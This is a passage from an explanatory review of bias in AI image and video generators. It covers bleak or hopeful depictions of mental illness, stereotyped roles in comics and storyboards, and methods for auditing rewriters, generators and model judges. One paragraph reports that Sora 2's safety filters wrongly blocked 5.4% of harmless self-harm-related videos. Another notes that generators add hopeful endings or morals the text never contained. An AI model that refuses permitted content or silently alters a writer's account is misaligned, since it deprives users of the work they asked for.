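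A study of two later generators shows that it is hard to say which one makes bleaker pictures. In *Investigating Disability Representations in Text-to-Image Models*, Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026) asked DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) for photos of a person with depression, anxiety disorder or bipolar disorder. Each generator made 100 pictures per condition. One model then answered questions about the pictures, and another classified the answers as positive, neutral or negative. The answers about overall mood were negative for 99.3% of SDXL's pictures and 88.0% of DALL·E 3's, and positive for 0.7% and 10.0%.

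Human raters found the opposite. Three raters compared pairs of pictures, one from each generator, and judged DALL·E 3's more negative in 66 of 93 choices. One rater accounted for much of that margin, picking DALL·E 3's 27 times out of 31, but the other two also picked DALL·E 3's more often.

Tian and colleagues think that the automatic method relied too much on faces. When the question was which emotion was visible on the person, more than 90% of the answers were neutral for both generators. People also noticed the dark rooms, hunched postures and isolation in DALL·E 3's more detailed scenes. The two tests also measured different things. One counted negative pictures, and the other compared two pictures to find the more negative one, so a generator could produce a few cheerful pictures and still make the rest bleaker.

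The researchers suggest that OpenAI's efforts to diversify its pictures may have made the stereotypes worse by adding exaggerated detail. That is possible, since OpenAI's rewriter added detail to most requests. But DALL·E 3 and SDXL also differ in their training data and design, and the researchers didn't switch the rewriting off, so they can't tell which difference mattered. The results still cast doubt on the idea that a developer's safeguards always make pictures of mental illness more hopeful.

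### The same event as a photo, a storyboard and a comic

Sora's app and API differed in many ways at once, so a cleaner way to study plots is to keep the event the same and change only the format of the picture. *Investigating Social Bias in Narrative Image Generation* (Park, Min and colleagues, 2026) uses 140 short prompts, half in English and half in Korean, from an existing test of bias in written stories. Each prompt describes two people and leaves open which one did what. In one, a grandson and his grandfather are trying to book a cab on Uber, and one of them is struggling with the app and ignoring the other's advice.

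Six generators drew each prompt as a realistic photo, a storyboard and a four-panel comic. The researchers labelled a picture biased if it followed the stereotype, for example by showing a grandfather who can't use the app. They labelled it counter-biased if it reversed the roles, and neutral if it was unclear which it did. They labelled the pictures by hand because an AI judge agreed with them on only 69.5% of those from the commercial generators. Only one person labelled each picture, but in a trial on 390 of the pictures the labellers agreed almost perfectly.

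On average, the four commercial generators produced biased photos 25.9% of the time. The rate was 9.6 percentage points higher for storyboards and 18.2 points higher for comics. The researchers conclude that narrative formats amplify stereotypes. Simple averages of their published table give slightly different numbers (26.4% for photos, with increases of 10.5 and 17.9 points) but the same trend.

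The biased share can't show on its own whether the generators leaned towards the stereotype, because it leaves out how often they did the reverse. The table gives the biased and neutral shares, and the counter-biased share is whatever remains:

counter-biased = 1 − biased − neutral

For GPT-Image-2's comics in English, that is 1 − 0.403 − 0.164 = 0.433, so this generator reversed the stereotype slightly more often than it followed it. The results for all four generators' comics were:

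| Generator | English, biased | English, counter-biased | Korean, biased | Korean, counter-biased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 38.8% | 40.3% | 43.5% | 26.1% |
| GPT-Image-2 | 40.3% | 43.3% | 48.5% | 36.8% |
| Nano Banana 2 | 44.9% | 36.2% | 49.3% | 35.8% |
| Nano Banana Pro | 44.6% | 43.1% | 44.4% | 38.1% |

Each percentage comes from fewer than 70 pictures, so the leads for the two GPT-Image generators in English are one and two pictures. Overall, the English comics show no clear lean in either direction. In Korean, the stereotyped version led for every generator.

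The averages for the three formats show how the results differed between the photo and the comic. The last column gives the biased share among only the pictures that favored one side.

| | Biased | Counter-biased | Neutral | Biased share of pictures that took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English photos | 20.9% | 13.4% | 65.7% | 61% |
| English storyboards | 34.2% | 29.6% | 36.2% | 54% |
| English comics | 42.2% | 40.7% | 17.1% | 51% |
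| Korean photos | 31.9% | 8.9% | 59.2% | 78% |
| Korean storyboards | 39.7% | 21.0% | 39.3% | 65% |
| Korean comics | 46.4% | 34.2% | 19.4% | 58% |

In both languages, the counter-biased share rose more than the biased share when the format changed from photos to comics, so the lean towards the stereotype weakened. Most photos didn't make clear who did what, perhaps because one moment can't easily show someone ignoring advice. A comic with four panels and speech bubbles has to assign those roles. Much of the rise in biased pictures therefore reflects a fall in neutral ones.

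The headline finding still matters for readers, who would see about twice as many stereotyped roles in English comics as in English photos. But if bias means a consistent tendency in one direction, the evidence for it was stronger in photos than in comics.

Strong tendencies can also cancel out and produce an even split. The researchers made 24 videos from three of the prompts, using Google's Veo 3.1 and a version of Sora 2. For a prompt about a design agency choosing between a 50-year-old and a 22-year-old for their ideas, 7 of 8 videos made the younger person the creative one, in line with the stereotype. For a prompt about whether a blind person or a nurse relied on others, 7 of 8 made it the nurse, against the stereotype. Half of these 16 videos therefore matched the stereotype, although the generators were nearly consistent on each prompt. The main test has one picture per generator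 for each prompt and format, so it can't show whether something similar happened in the comics.

GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote stories from the same prompts, and both reversed the stereotypes more often than they followed them. GPT-5.5 followed them in 24% of its stories and reversed them in 33%, while Gemini 3.5 Flash followed them in 31% and reversed them in 38%. A model judge labelled the stories, so these figures are only roughly comparable with those for the pictures. The results suggest that writing out a plot first wouldn't necessarily introduce the stereotype.

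Newer systems may behave differently. OpenAI set 1 December 2026 as the shutdown date for GPT-Image-1.5 and plans to retire GPT-Image-2 in February 2027.

### Generators with almost no bias

The two open generators, SDXL and FLUX.1-dev, look like the fairest in the study largely because they failed to draw the story. Their biased shares were between 0% and 8.6%, and 93.6% of their pictures were neutral. Some of their responses to Korean prompts were Japanese-style pictures or pictures of food. A picture of food doesn't stereotype a character such as a grandfather because it leaves the character out.

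The table implies that 54 of the 840 pictures from these two generators showed who played which part, and that 32 of those (59%) matched the stereotype. This sample is too small to support a firm conclusion, but it gives no reason to think that the generators would be fairer if they followed prompts better. A fair generator would draw both people and what happened to them, and would vary who played which part from one run to the next.

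The same caution applies to emotional texts. A system that turned every account of a breakdown into an empty landscape would never get the writer's gender wrong or add a false ending, but it would also leave out what the writer had said.

### Reasons that nobody gave

Park and colleagues found that the generators often supplied a reason for a person's behavior, and that the reason depended on who the person was. When a blind person relied on others, the pictures showed practical help with everyday tasks. When a nurse relied on others, the pictures showed a woman who was emotionally vulnerable or who depended on a man, although the prompt did not specify the nurse's gender or emotions.

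Another prompt is about an optometrist and a truck driver who have agreed to raise money for their church. One does well, while the other mixes up dates and forgets tasks. When the truck driver failed, the story showed confusion or incompetence, but when the optometrist failed, the cause was a busy schedule or a heavy workload. Veo 3.1 added canned laughter to a video of the truck driver's failure.

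The dependent nurse and the overworked optometrist would both count as counter-biased, since each reverses the stereotype its prompt was written to test. Yet one picture introduces a stereotype about women, and the other portrays the professional's behavior as excusable. The counter-biased shares include some pictures that are still prejudiced, so the even split in the English comics is less reassuring than it looks. The researchers describe these cases but don't count them, so it isn't clear how common they are.

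An invented reason could do more damage in a personal account. In "I could not get out of bed after she left," the writer gives the reason. A four-panel version might add an empty bottle or an unopened bill, which a viewer would take as part of the explanation. Something similar happened with prompts about mental illness, which is hard to show in a face. One photo showed the person with purple hair, one storyboard had a close-up of drinks, and one comic stated the illness in its speech bubbles and narration.

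Some comics also added a moral. One included a statement that people eat vegetables "regardless of one's shape". In another, a man was turned down for a job "not only because of his facial tattoos". A third ended with an unfriendly Christian neighbour making up with a Buddhist one. The researchers think safety training may have caused these additions, which is plausible, but they couldn't inspect the systems to check. Of the three additions, the reconciliation changes its story the most, because it ends a conflict that the prompt left unresolved.

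### Whom a hopeful ending serves

There is a reasonable case for steering pictures of despair towards hope. The Sora app showed its videos to strangers, some of whom would have been depressed, and a feed full of people sitting hopelessly on beds could make them feel worse. Videos that showed a recovery might suggest to them that things can change. The person who wrote the text can need protection too. One student who used MentalImager was frightened by the dark pictures of her own depression.

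None of these studies tested how viewers react, so both the benefit and the possible harm are guesses. Flathers and colleagues warn that such videos may shape how long patients expect recovery to take. Someone who has been ill for a year may not be encouraged by watching another person recover in nine seconds, and could just as easily feel that they are failing at something everyone else finds quick.

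Safety filters already restrict some expression in return for protection. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) reports that in testing, the filters stopped 99.7% of unsafe self-harm videos, the best result among six categories, but wrongly blocked 5.4% of harmless ones, the worst result. As in OpenAI's tests of its image filters, the prompts were deliberately difficult. Still, users at least know that something has gone wrong when a filter blocks a video, whereas nothing alerts them when a model adds a sunrise that the text did not contain.

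Adding a hopeful ending is easiest to justify when the input is one word and the result goes to the public. The word "depression" doesn't specify an ending, so showing a recovery doesn't contradict it, although doing so 78% of the time is still a bias. A hopeful ending is much harder to justify when someone has written an account of their own life, because a doctor who sees a picture that ends in sunlight may think the illness is over.

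A faithful depiction isn't always bleak, though. The invented diary passage turns slightly when the brother rings a second time and the writer answers. A plot like the app's would probably replace that with a walk in the sun, and a still scene like the API's would leave the writer in bed with the phone ringing. A sequence that followed the text would instead end with the writer picking up the phone, since the passage doesn't say whether the call helped.

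A developer could apply stricter rules to sharing pictures than to drawing them, which would protect strangers without changing what writers say. The system could draw a private diary entry as written, within the limits on self-harm content, and check the picture again only if the writer wanted to post it. If the system did add a hopeful ending, it could tell the writer and offer a version without one.

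## How to measure these biases

Auditors of these biases have to run each text many times, and save the descriptions as well as the pictures so they can tell which step made each change.

### Comparing each step separately

The basic audit compares each passage with the visual description a language model writes from it, then compares that description with the picture. Each passage goes through the system many times, in a new conversation each time because earlier pictures can influence later ones. The settings should stay the same throughout, since according to *Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026), the mix of people in the pictures can change with the guidance scale, which controls how strongly a generator follows its prompt.

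When a product hides its descriptions, an auditor can build a similar chain from a language model and a generator whose outputs are both visible. This shows what the models do, but not what the product's own system prompt adds.

Running the same passages with rewriting switched off shows how much the rewriter contributes. There are also useful conditions between on and off. *PromptSMC* (2026), which uses language models to rewrite image prompts, includes three instructions that an auditor could borrow:

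- The minimal version only allows rephrasing, with no change of meaning and no added details.
- The constrained version forbids new objects and attributes but lets the model vary the "photographic presentation".
- The extensive version asks for a more detailed prompt that keeps the original intent.

If young women appeared only under the extensive version, the request for detail would be the likely cause. The constrained version can still change the mood of an emotional text, because photographic presentation includes lighting.

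An auditor can isolate the generator's effect by keeping a description fixed and changing one word. *Strike a POSE* (2026) does this with short prompts about people at work, changing only "man", "woman" or "person", and compares pose, gaze, activity and clothing in the images. An auditor could do the same with a description of a man, a woman or "a person" in an unmade bed. If the women were curled up and the men were sitting on the edge of the mattress, the generator would have added a stereotype that a count of men and women would not reveal.

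### An invented audit of forty passages

Suppose an auditor collects 40 diary passages that don't state the writer's gender. A language model writes ten descriptions of each passage, and an image generator draws one picture per description. Suppose also that whenever a description names a gender, the picture shows that gender.

| Gender in the description | Descriptions | Pictures of a woman | Pictures of a man |
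|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | 208 | 208 | 0 |
| Man | 52 | 0 | 52 |
| Neither | 140 | 84 | 56 |
| Total | 400 | 292 | 108 |

Women appear in 73% of the pictures:

208 + 84 = 292

292 / 400 = 0.73

The description settled the gender in 208 of these pictures, and the generator settled it in the other 84. But these numbers don't show how much each step contributed to the skew, because even a balanced system would draw some women. With equal shares as the reference, the rewriter named 78 more women than expected, and the generator drew 14 more:

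208 − 260 × 0.5 = 78

84 − 140 × 0.5 = 14

The rewriter therefore accounts for 78 of the 92 extra women, or about 85%.

In a real audit, some pictures would contradict their descriptions, so the auditor should count those errors separately for descriptions of women and descriptions of men. Qwen-Image, for example, drew a man every time the prompt specified a female mover.

The wording of the 140 open descriptions matters too. In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, GPT Image 1.5 drew men 99% of the time for "a human being" but only 27.5% of the time for "someone". Each figure comes from 400 pictures, so the difference isn't due to chance. A rewriter could reverse the result by swapping one phrase for the other, without naming a gender.

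The generator's 60% also applies only to the descriptions that the rewriter left open, and those may come from unusual passages. To measure the generator's default for all 40 texts, the auditor would have to rerun them and instruct the rewriter to write "a person" every time.

### Why 400 pictures are not 400 observations

Ten pictures of one passage have a lot in common. If the passage mentions knitting, the rewriter may write "a woman" all ten times, and the last nine pictures then add little information about how it treats other diaries. If every passage always produced the same gender each time it was rewritten, the audit would have only 40 independent observations, one per passage.

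The design effect, the same correction as for the students' 100 descriptions, measures how much information the repetition costs. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, gives the formula

design effect = 1 + ρ(n − 1)

where n is the number of pictures per passage and ρ is the correlation between pictures of the same passage. If ρ is 0.5, then

1 + 0.5 × (10 − 1) = 5.5

400 / 5.5 ≈ 73

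The 400 pictures provide about as much information as 73 independent ones, so the margin of error on the 73% figure grows from about 4 percentage points to about 10.

An auditor doesn't need to guess ρ. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a clustered standard error that uses the data directly:

SE_clustered = √( SE² + (1/N²) Σ_c Σ_i Σ_{j≠i} (s_ic − s̄)(s_jc − s̄) )

Here SE is the ordinary standard error, N is the total number of pictures, s_ic is 1 if picture i of passage c shows a woman and 0 otherwise, and s̄ is the average score. When pictures of the same passage tend to agree, the products are mostly positive and the error grows. If every passage has the same number of pictures, a simpler method gives nearly the same answer. The auditor calculates the percentage of women for each passage, then divides the standard deviation of the 40 percentages by √40. A standard deviation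 of 33 points would give a standard error of about 5 points, which matches the example.

Another option is to resample the data many times and measure how much the result varies. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, resamples whole clusters. Here, a cluster is one passage with all ten of its pictures.

These corrections change what we can conclude from the invented audit. The rewriter named a woman in 80% of the descriptions that gave a gender. With a design effect of 5.5, the margin of error is about 11 points, so the lean towards women is still clear. The generator's 60% is less certain, because even a design effect of 2 would give a plausible range of 49% to 71%, which includes an even split.

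Forty passages may also be too few for the corrections to work well. *GYROval* cites a usual minimum of about 50 clusters. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues that standard intervals fail with small samples and favours a Bayesian model of the clusters.

Adding passages helps more than adding repeats. With the same ρ, 100 passages with four pictures each would give as much information as 160 independent pictures, instead of 73. Some repeats are still necessary, since a single picture can't show whether the system always treats a passage the same way.

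### Choosing a reference distribution

The finding that the rewriter produced 78 extra women depends on the choice of equal shares as the reference. For gender, population shares give almost the same answer. But suppose that 30 of the 40 passages came from women, and that when other people read the passages without seeing any pictures, they imagined a woman 65% of the time. If the same reference share applies to every passage, the results are:

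| Reference | Expected share of women | Rewriter's excess | Generator's excess | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal or population shares | 50% | +78 | +14 | +92 |
| Human readers | 65% | +39 | −7 | +32 |
| Actual authors | 75% | +13 | −21 | −8 |

The same pictures show far too many women by one standard and slightly too few by another. Each reference answers a different question.

Comparing the outputs with **equal shares** for each group shows whether the system favours any of them. Fair Discrepancy already uses this reference. Equal shares suit gender better than age, since few people would expect as many writers over 60 as under 30.

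An auditor who uses population shares to check whether the system reflects a particular public has to say which country and age range that public covers. People who keep diaries or use a diary app may differ from the public.

**The actual authors** are the most relevant reference for an app that illustrates people's own lives. But a matching total can hide many individual errors. By the same matching formula as before, a system that knew nothing about the writers would get their gender right only about 62% of the time:

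0.73 × 0.75 + 0.27 × 0.25 ≈ 0.62

Comparing the model's output with human readers' guesses shows whether the model adds anything to what people already assume. The guesses aren't a standard of fairness, because readers have stereotypes too. The survey should let readers answer "nobody in particular" when asked about gender. Otherwise they will have to invent one, as the generator does.

Auditors should choose a reference before they see the results. Nizam and Davis (2026), in *Who Defines Fairness?*, built this rule into a method they call target-based prompting. The user declares a target, such as equal shares or national statistics. A language model looks up the relevant figures, with sources and a confidence score, and writes prompts for different groups in those proportions. The measure of success is

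alignment error = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)²

where pᵢ is a group's share of the pictures and qᵢ is its share in the target. For the invented audit, this would be 0.23² + 0.23² ≈ 0.106 against equal shares, and 0.02² + 0.02² = 0.0008 against the actual authors.

Emotional prompts are a problem for this method because there are no demographic statistics on groups such as happy people. Nizam and Davis instruct their language model to return no demographic data, and a confidence of zero, for prompts such as "a happy person". The system then defaults to equal shares of six skin types unless the user sets another target. This is more honest than inventing a statistic, but equal shares are still a choice and don't describe any real population.

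Real statistics can also be a bad target. The researchers reject arrest and poverty figures for prompts such as "a person suspected of a crime" because those figures reflect things like policing patterns. By the same reasoning, a clinic's patient records would be a poor target for pictures of depression, since they leave out people who were never diagnosed.

### A checklist for facts

Before anyone looks at the outputs, two readers should list what each passage states. They then check each fact in the description and again in the picture, and code it as kept, changed, dropped or added. Applied to the invented diary passage about the stone and the brother's calls, the checklist looks like this:

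| What to check | Passage | Description | Picture | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place: is the writer in bed? | yes | yes | yes | kept |
| Writer: is it a woman? | not stated | yes | yes | added in the description |
| Other people: does a brother ring? | yes | not stated | can't tell | dropped in the description |
| Cause: has someone left? | yes | not stated | can't tell | dropped in the description |
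| Ending: does the writer answer? | yes | no | can't tell | changed in the description |
| Object: is the phone lit up? | not stated | yes | no | added in the description, lost in the picture |
| Expression: is there a tear? | not stated | not stated | yes | added in the picture |

Coders often can't answer a question about time or cause from a still picture, so without the "can't tell" option they would have to guess.

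The counts from each step show where the losses occur. Suppose that 25 of the 40 passages mention another person, which gives 250 descriptions. If 150 of those descriptions keep the person and 120 of the pictures show them, the retention rates are

150 / 250 = 60% in the description

120 / 150 = 80% in the picture

0.60 × 0.80 = 48% overall

Improving the generator could recover at most 30 of the 130 missing people. The other 100 were gone before it started.

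Existing coding schemes need some changes for diaries. The codes in *Text-to-Image Prompt Optimization for Unseen Rewards* (2025) cover changes to entities, attributes, counts, relations and style. They suit ordinary prompts, but they don't count compatible additions as style drift, so a rewriter could add rain on the window unless the text ruled it out. The rules also allow a rewriter to omit a number or a relation as long as the new text doesn't contradict the original. "My brother rang twice" could become "a man calls", which loses the family tie and the second call.

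Details that the model adds need at least two codes, one for harmless additions and one for new facts about the writer. Some additions help the generator draw what the text states. For example, the rewriter in *Boogu-Image-0.1* expands "five apples" into a description that gives each apple a position, which makes the generator more likely to draw five. A bed frame under the writer's mattress is similarly harmless, but an empty bottle beside the mattress would be coded as a new fact.

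### Automatic questions about the text and the picture

Checking hundreds of pictures by hand is slow, so researchers have automated the check. In *TIFA* (2023), an early example, a language model turns a prompt into questions, and another model answers them from the picture. The score is the share of answers that match the prompt. On 800 pictures made from 160 texts, these scores agreed with human ratings better than earlier measures did.

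Many later versions simplified the scoring by writing every question so that the right answer is yes. Ramos, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *DEPICT*, show that this fails when a text says that something is absent or didn't happen. Their method asks each question twice, once about the picture and once about the text alone, and scores how well the answers agree. If pᵥ is the probability of "yes" from the picture and pₜ the probability from the text, then, in simplified form,

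agreement = pᵥpₜ + (1 − pᵥ)(1 − pₜ)

Take a picture of the first call in the diary passage, "I let it ring", and the question "Is the person answering the phone?" Suppose that pₜ is 0.05 and pᵥ is 0.10, so both answers are almost certainly no. A method that expects yes gives the picture 0.10. The agreement score is

0.10 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.86

On a multiple-choice test with negated captions, the change raised accuracy from 19% to 88%. Asking a single question about the whole caption reached 85%, but it can't show which fact was wrong.

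With the largest model tested, the full DEPICT score correlated with human ratings at 0.67 to 0.78 on three collections of pictures. A similarity score from BLIP-2, the model whose scores were unrelated to the students' ratings of their distress pictures, correlated at only 0.14 to 0.43. In all three collections, people rated how well a picture fitted someone else's text.

DEPICT also has a feature that makes it unsuitable for finding demographic defaults. It weights each question by how clearly the text answers it:

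weight = |2pₜ − 1|

If the passage doesn't reveal whether the writer is a woman, pₜ is about 0.5 and the weight is about 0. This weighting is sensible for checking that a picture follows its text, but a bias audit depends on the questions that the text leaves open.

An audit therefore needs another list of questions, to be answered for every picture regardless of the text. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) uses four such yes/no questions, called a "habit probe", to detect visual styles that nobody requested. For diary pictures, the questions could include whether it is raining, whether the person is alone, whether the person looks under 40, and whether the scene ends in sunlight. One rainy picture would not show a bias, but if 70% of the pictures showed rain when only 5% of the passages mentioned it, the rain would clearly be an addition.

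### Coding a metaphor

For a metaphor, coders can answer three yes/no questions about each picture and combine the answers afterwards.

| Is the object from the metaphor visible? | Does its meaning come across? | Is there a stock symbol that the text didn't mention? | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | no | words only |
| no | yes | no | meaning only |
| yes | yes | no | both |
| no | no | yes | stock symbol |
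| no | no | no | dropped |

Other combinations can occur, such as a stone with a storm cloud above it, so coders should keep all three answers as well as the label. The question about meaning should go to people who haven't read the passage, because those who have will tend to see sadness in almost any picture of a bed. The people answering could choose from several feelings, including pain and ordinary tiredness.

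The description needs to be coded separately, since a rewriter may treat the metaphor as a mistake. *Maestro* (2025) describes a system that improves prompts over several rounds and includes a check for this. It reports that a language model may judge a fantastical request illogical and propose a "fix" that changes what the user wanted. A rewriter might turn the stone on the writer's chest into a heavy blanket, which is more believable but loses the metaphor.

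Model judges can help with this coding, within limits. In a study of visual metaphors, Chen and colleagues compared two model judges with five trained people on 200 pictures. On scales from 1 to 5, their default judge was off by less than 0.8 points on average. That may be good enough to separate a strong generator from a weak one, but not to interpret a difference of 0.2, especially if the errors lean in one direction. They could well lean toward literal pictures, because the Semantic Alignment Gap shows that many models prefer them.

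### Recall and false positives for emotions

A system might add fear to pictures of texts that contain none. Counting how often frightening texts produce frightening pictures would not reveal this, so an audit needs two rates for each emotion:

recall = pictures with the emotion / texts with the emotion, counting only texts that have it

false-positive rate = pictures with the emotion / texts without the emotion, counting only texts that lack it

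Mehta and Buntain (2024), in *Generating Fearful Images*, measured recall and false-positive rates for each emotion using 10,000 Stable Diffusion pictures and their user-written prompts. One classifier labelled the emotion in each prompt, and another predicted the emotion each picture would evoke. Fear had the highest recall, at about 60%, and the highest false-positive rate, at nearly 40%.

For example, a generator might receive 1,000 prompts, of which 100 contain fear, and make 60 frightening pictures from those 100 and 360 from the other 900. Only 14% of its frightening pictures (60 of 420) would then come from prompts containing fear. Reporting only its recall, which is 60%, would make the generator look better at handling fear than it is.

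Later, the researchers tested SDXL and GPT-Image-1.5 on 1,642 of the prompts, and fear again had the highest rates. OpenAI's system had rejected nearly half of the 3,000 prompts they tried, often because they included people's names.

The measurement has several weak points. The picture classifier has no neutral category, so it assigns an emotion even to a picture of a plain chair. On photographs with human labels, its average false-positive rates were below 20% for every emotion, which suggests that its errors explain some but not all of the 40%. The text classifier learned from online comments labelled with the emotion their authors seemed to express, while the picture classifier predicts what viewers feel. If someone writes excitedly about a monster and gets a picture of a frightening one, the picture would count as a false positive even though it matches the text.

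The picture classifier's training labels are also doubtful. It learned from EmoSet, whose annotators only confirmed or rejected one suggested emotion per picture. In *MultiEmo-Bench*, Chen, Furusawa and colleagues (2026) showed 10,344 pictures from EmoSet and a similar collection to 20 people each and let them choose any emotions they felt. The most common choice matched the original label for only 48% of the pictures. The match rate across the full collections is probably higher, since the researchers included about half of the pictures because an AI model had disputed the label. Pictures labelled "anger" got an average of 7.2 votes for fear and 4.8 for anger. That error would make a classifier detect too little fear, so it doesn't explain the main result.

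### Expressed and evoked emotions

A picture of an angry man may frighten viewers, so an audit should specify whether it measures the emotion the person in the picture shows or the one viewers feel. Xing, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested both in *EmoGenie*. They wrote 800 short prompts, each aimed at a particular emotion, and ran them all through eight image generators. Fifteen people rated each of the 6,400 pictures.

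GPT-Image-2 was best at showing an emotion on a person, and viewers recognised the intended one in 91% of its pictures. It succeeded 75% of the time when the aim was to make viewers feel an emotion. Anger was by far the hardest emotion to evoke, with success rates from 0% to 38% depending on the generator. This may be partly due to the prompts. One describes graffiti on a freshly painted wall, which might anger only the wall's owner. Testing viewers' reactions to photographs of the same scenes would show how much anger a good picture can evoke.

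These success rates are a form of recall. Without the matching false-positive rates, we can't tell whether newer generators still add fear when the prompt doesn't ask for it. Someone could find out by counting how often fear came first in the viewers' votes for the other prompts.

A single label also hides disagreement among viewers. *Socratis* (Deng, Ray and colleagues, 2023) collected responses from an average of eight people to each of 2,075 pictures with captions, most of them from the news. Participants named emotions that a person might feel and explained why. For a picture of the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny, one response was fear for his life and another was hope because someone was standing up for the Russian people. The exact amount of disagreement means little, because the researchers chose some pictures whose mood clashed with the caption and paid a bonus for naming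 the most popular emotion. But the reasons show that people can respond differently without anyone misreading the picture.

For a diary, it makes sense to compare the distribution of emotions in two groups. One group reads the passage, the other sees only the picture, and both choose from the same list of emotions. If 40% of readers but only 5% of viewers felt some relief when the writer answered the brother's call, the picture would have lost most of the relief, even if sadness was the most common emotion in both groups.

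### Checking the judges

Any software that labels the pictures needs to be checked against human labels. *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing* (2026) uses several models as judges and has people label a sample of the same pictures. The sample should come from the pictures being audited, because a face classifier that works on passport-style portraits may fail on a figure under a blanket.

The test can also correct the results. Suppose that a classifier recognises 98% of the women in the human-labelled sample but mistakes 10% of the men for women. If it finds women in 60% of the 140 open cases, the true share is about

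(0.60 − 0.10) / (0.98 − 0.10) ≈ 0.57

The generator's excess would fall from 14 women to about 10. This correction assumes that the human labels are right and that the classifier makes the same errors in the rest of the pictures.

Most face classifiers, such as FairFace, offer only two genders. Auditors should add a "can't tell" category and report how often it is used, so that hidden and ambiguous faces are still counted. Make-up can also distort measurements of skin tone. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* found that visible blush on women's cheeks affected these measurements, so make-up may explain some of the apparent difference between men and women.

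A judge that labels a picture shouldn't be shown the description or told whether rewriting was on. If it sees the description, it may label an ambiguous figure a woman because the description mentions one, and miss errors in the drawing. A second judge from another developer can catch some mistakes, but two models may share a bias, so their agreement can't replace the human sample.

Model judges are weakest on emotion. In Xing and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.5 correctly answered 69% of questions about expressed emotion and 56% of those about evoked emotion. Guessing would have scored about 44% on either. Some of the questions concerned intensity or visual quality rather than the emotion itself. Combining judges may not help. GPT-5 matched the viewers' most common emotion for 51% of the pictures in *MultiEmo-Bench*, but for 47% when it was also given two other models' answers.

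### When only the author can judge

Readers are bad at telling what a writer felt. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had 123 people in the United States label the emotions they had expressed in 729 of their own social media posts. Six other people and five language models then labelled the same posts.

The researchers used the F1 score, which is 1 when a reader finds all of the author's emotions and adds no others. Readers of the same gender, race and age group as the author scored 0.32 on average. Readers who differed on at least two of these scored 0.28, and the language models scored 0.40. Exact matches are hard with 28 categories, and authors labelled posts that could be a year old. Even so, a model judge that outperforms human readers can still be wrong about the author much of the time. For grief and sadness, readers similar to the author matched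 or outperformed the models.

An audit of personal writing should question the writers before they see any pictures, because a striking picture could change their answers. The writers can mark the facts that a picture must keep, say whether it should show the object named in a metaphor, and describe their own appearance. The auditor can then use these answers as a fixed standard for judging the pictures.

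After seeing the pictures, authors can rate how well each one matches what they meant and, separately, how much they like it, since someone may like a picture because it flatters them or hate an accurate one. Showing them the description also helps, because an author who rejects a picture can then point to the sentence that is wrong, or confirm that the description is right and the image generator introduced the error.
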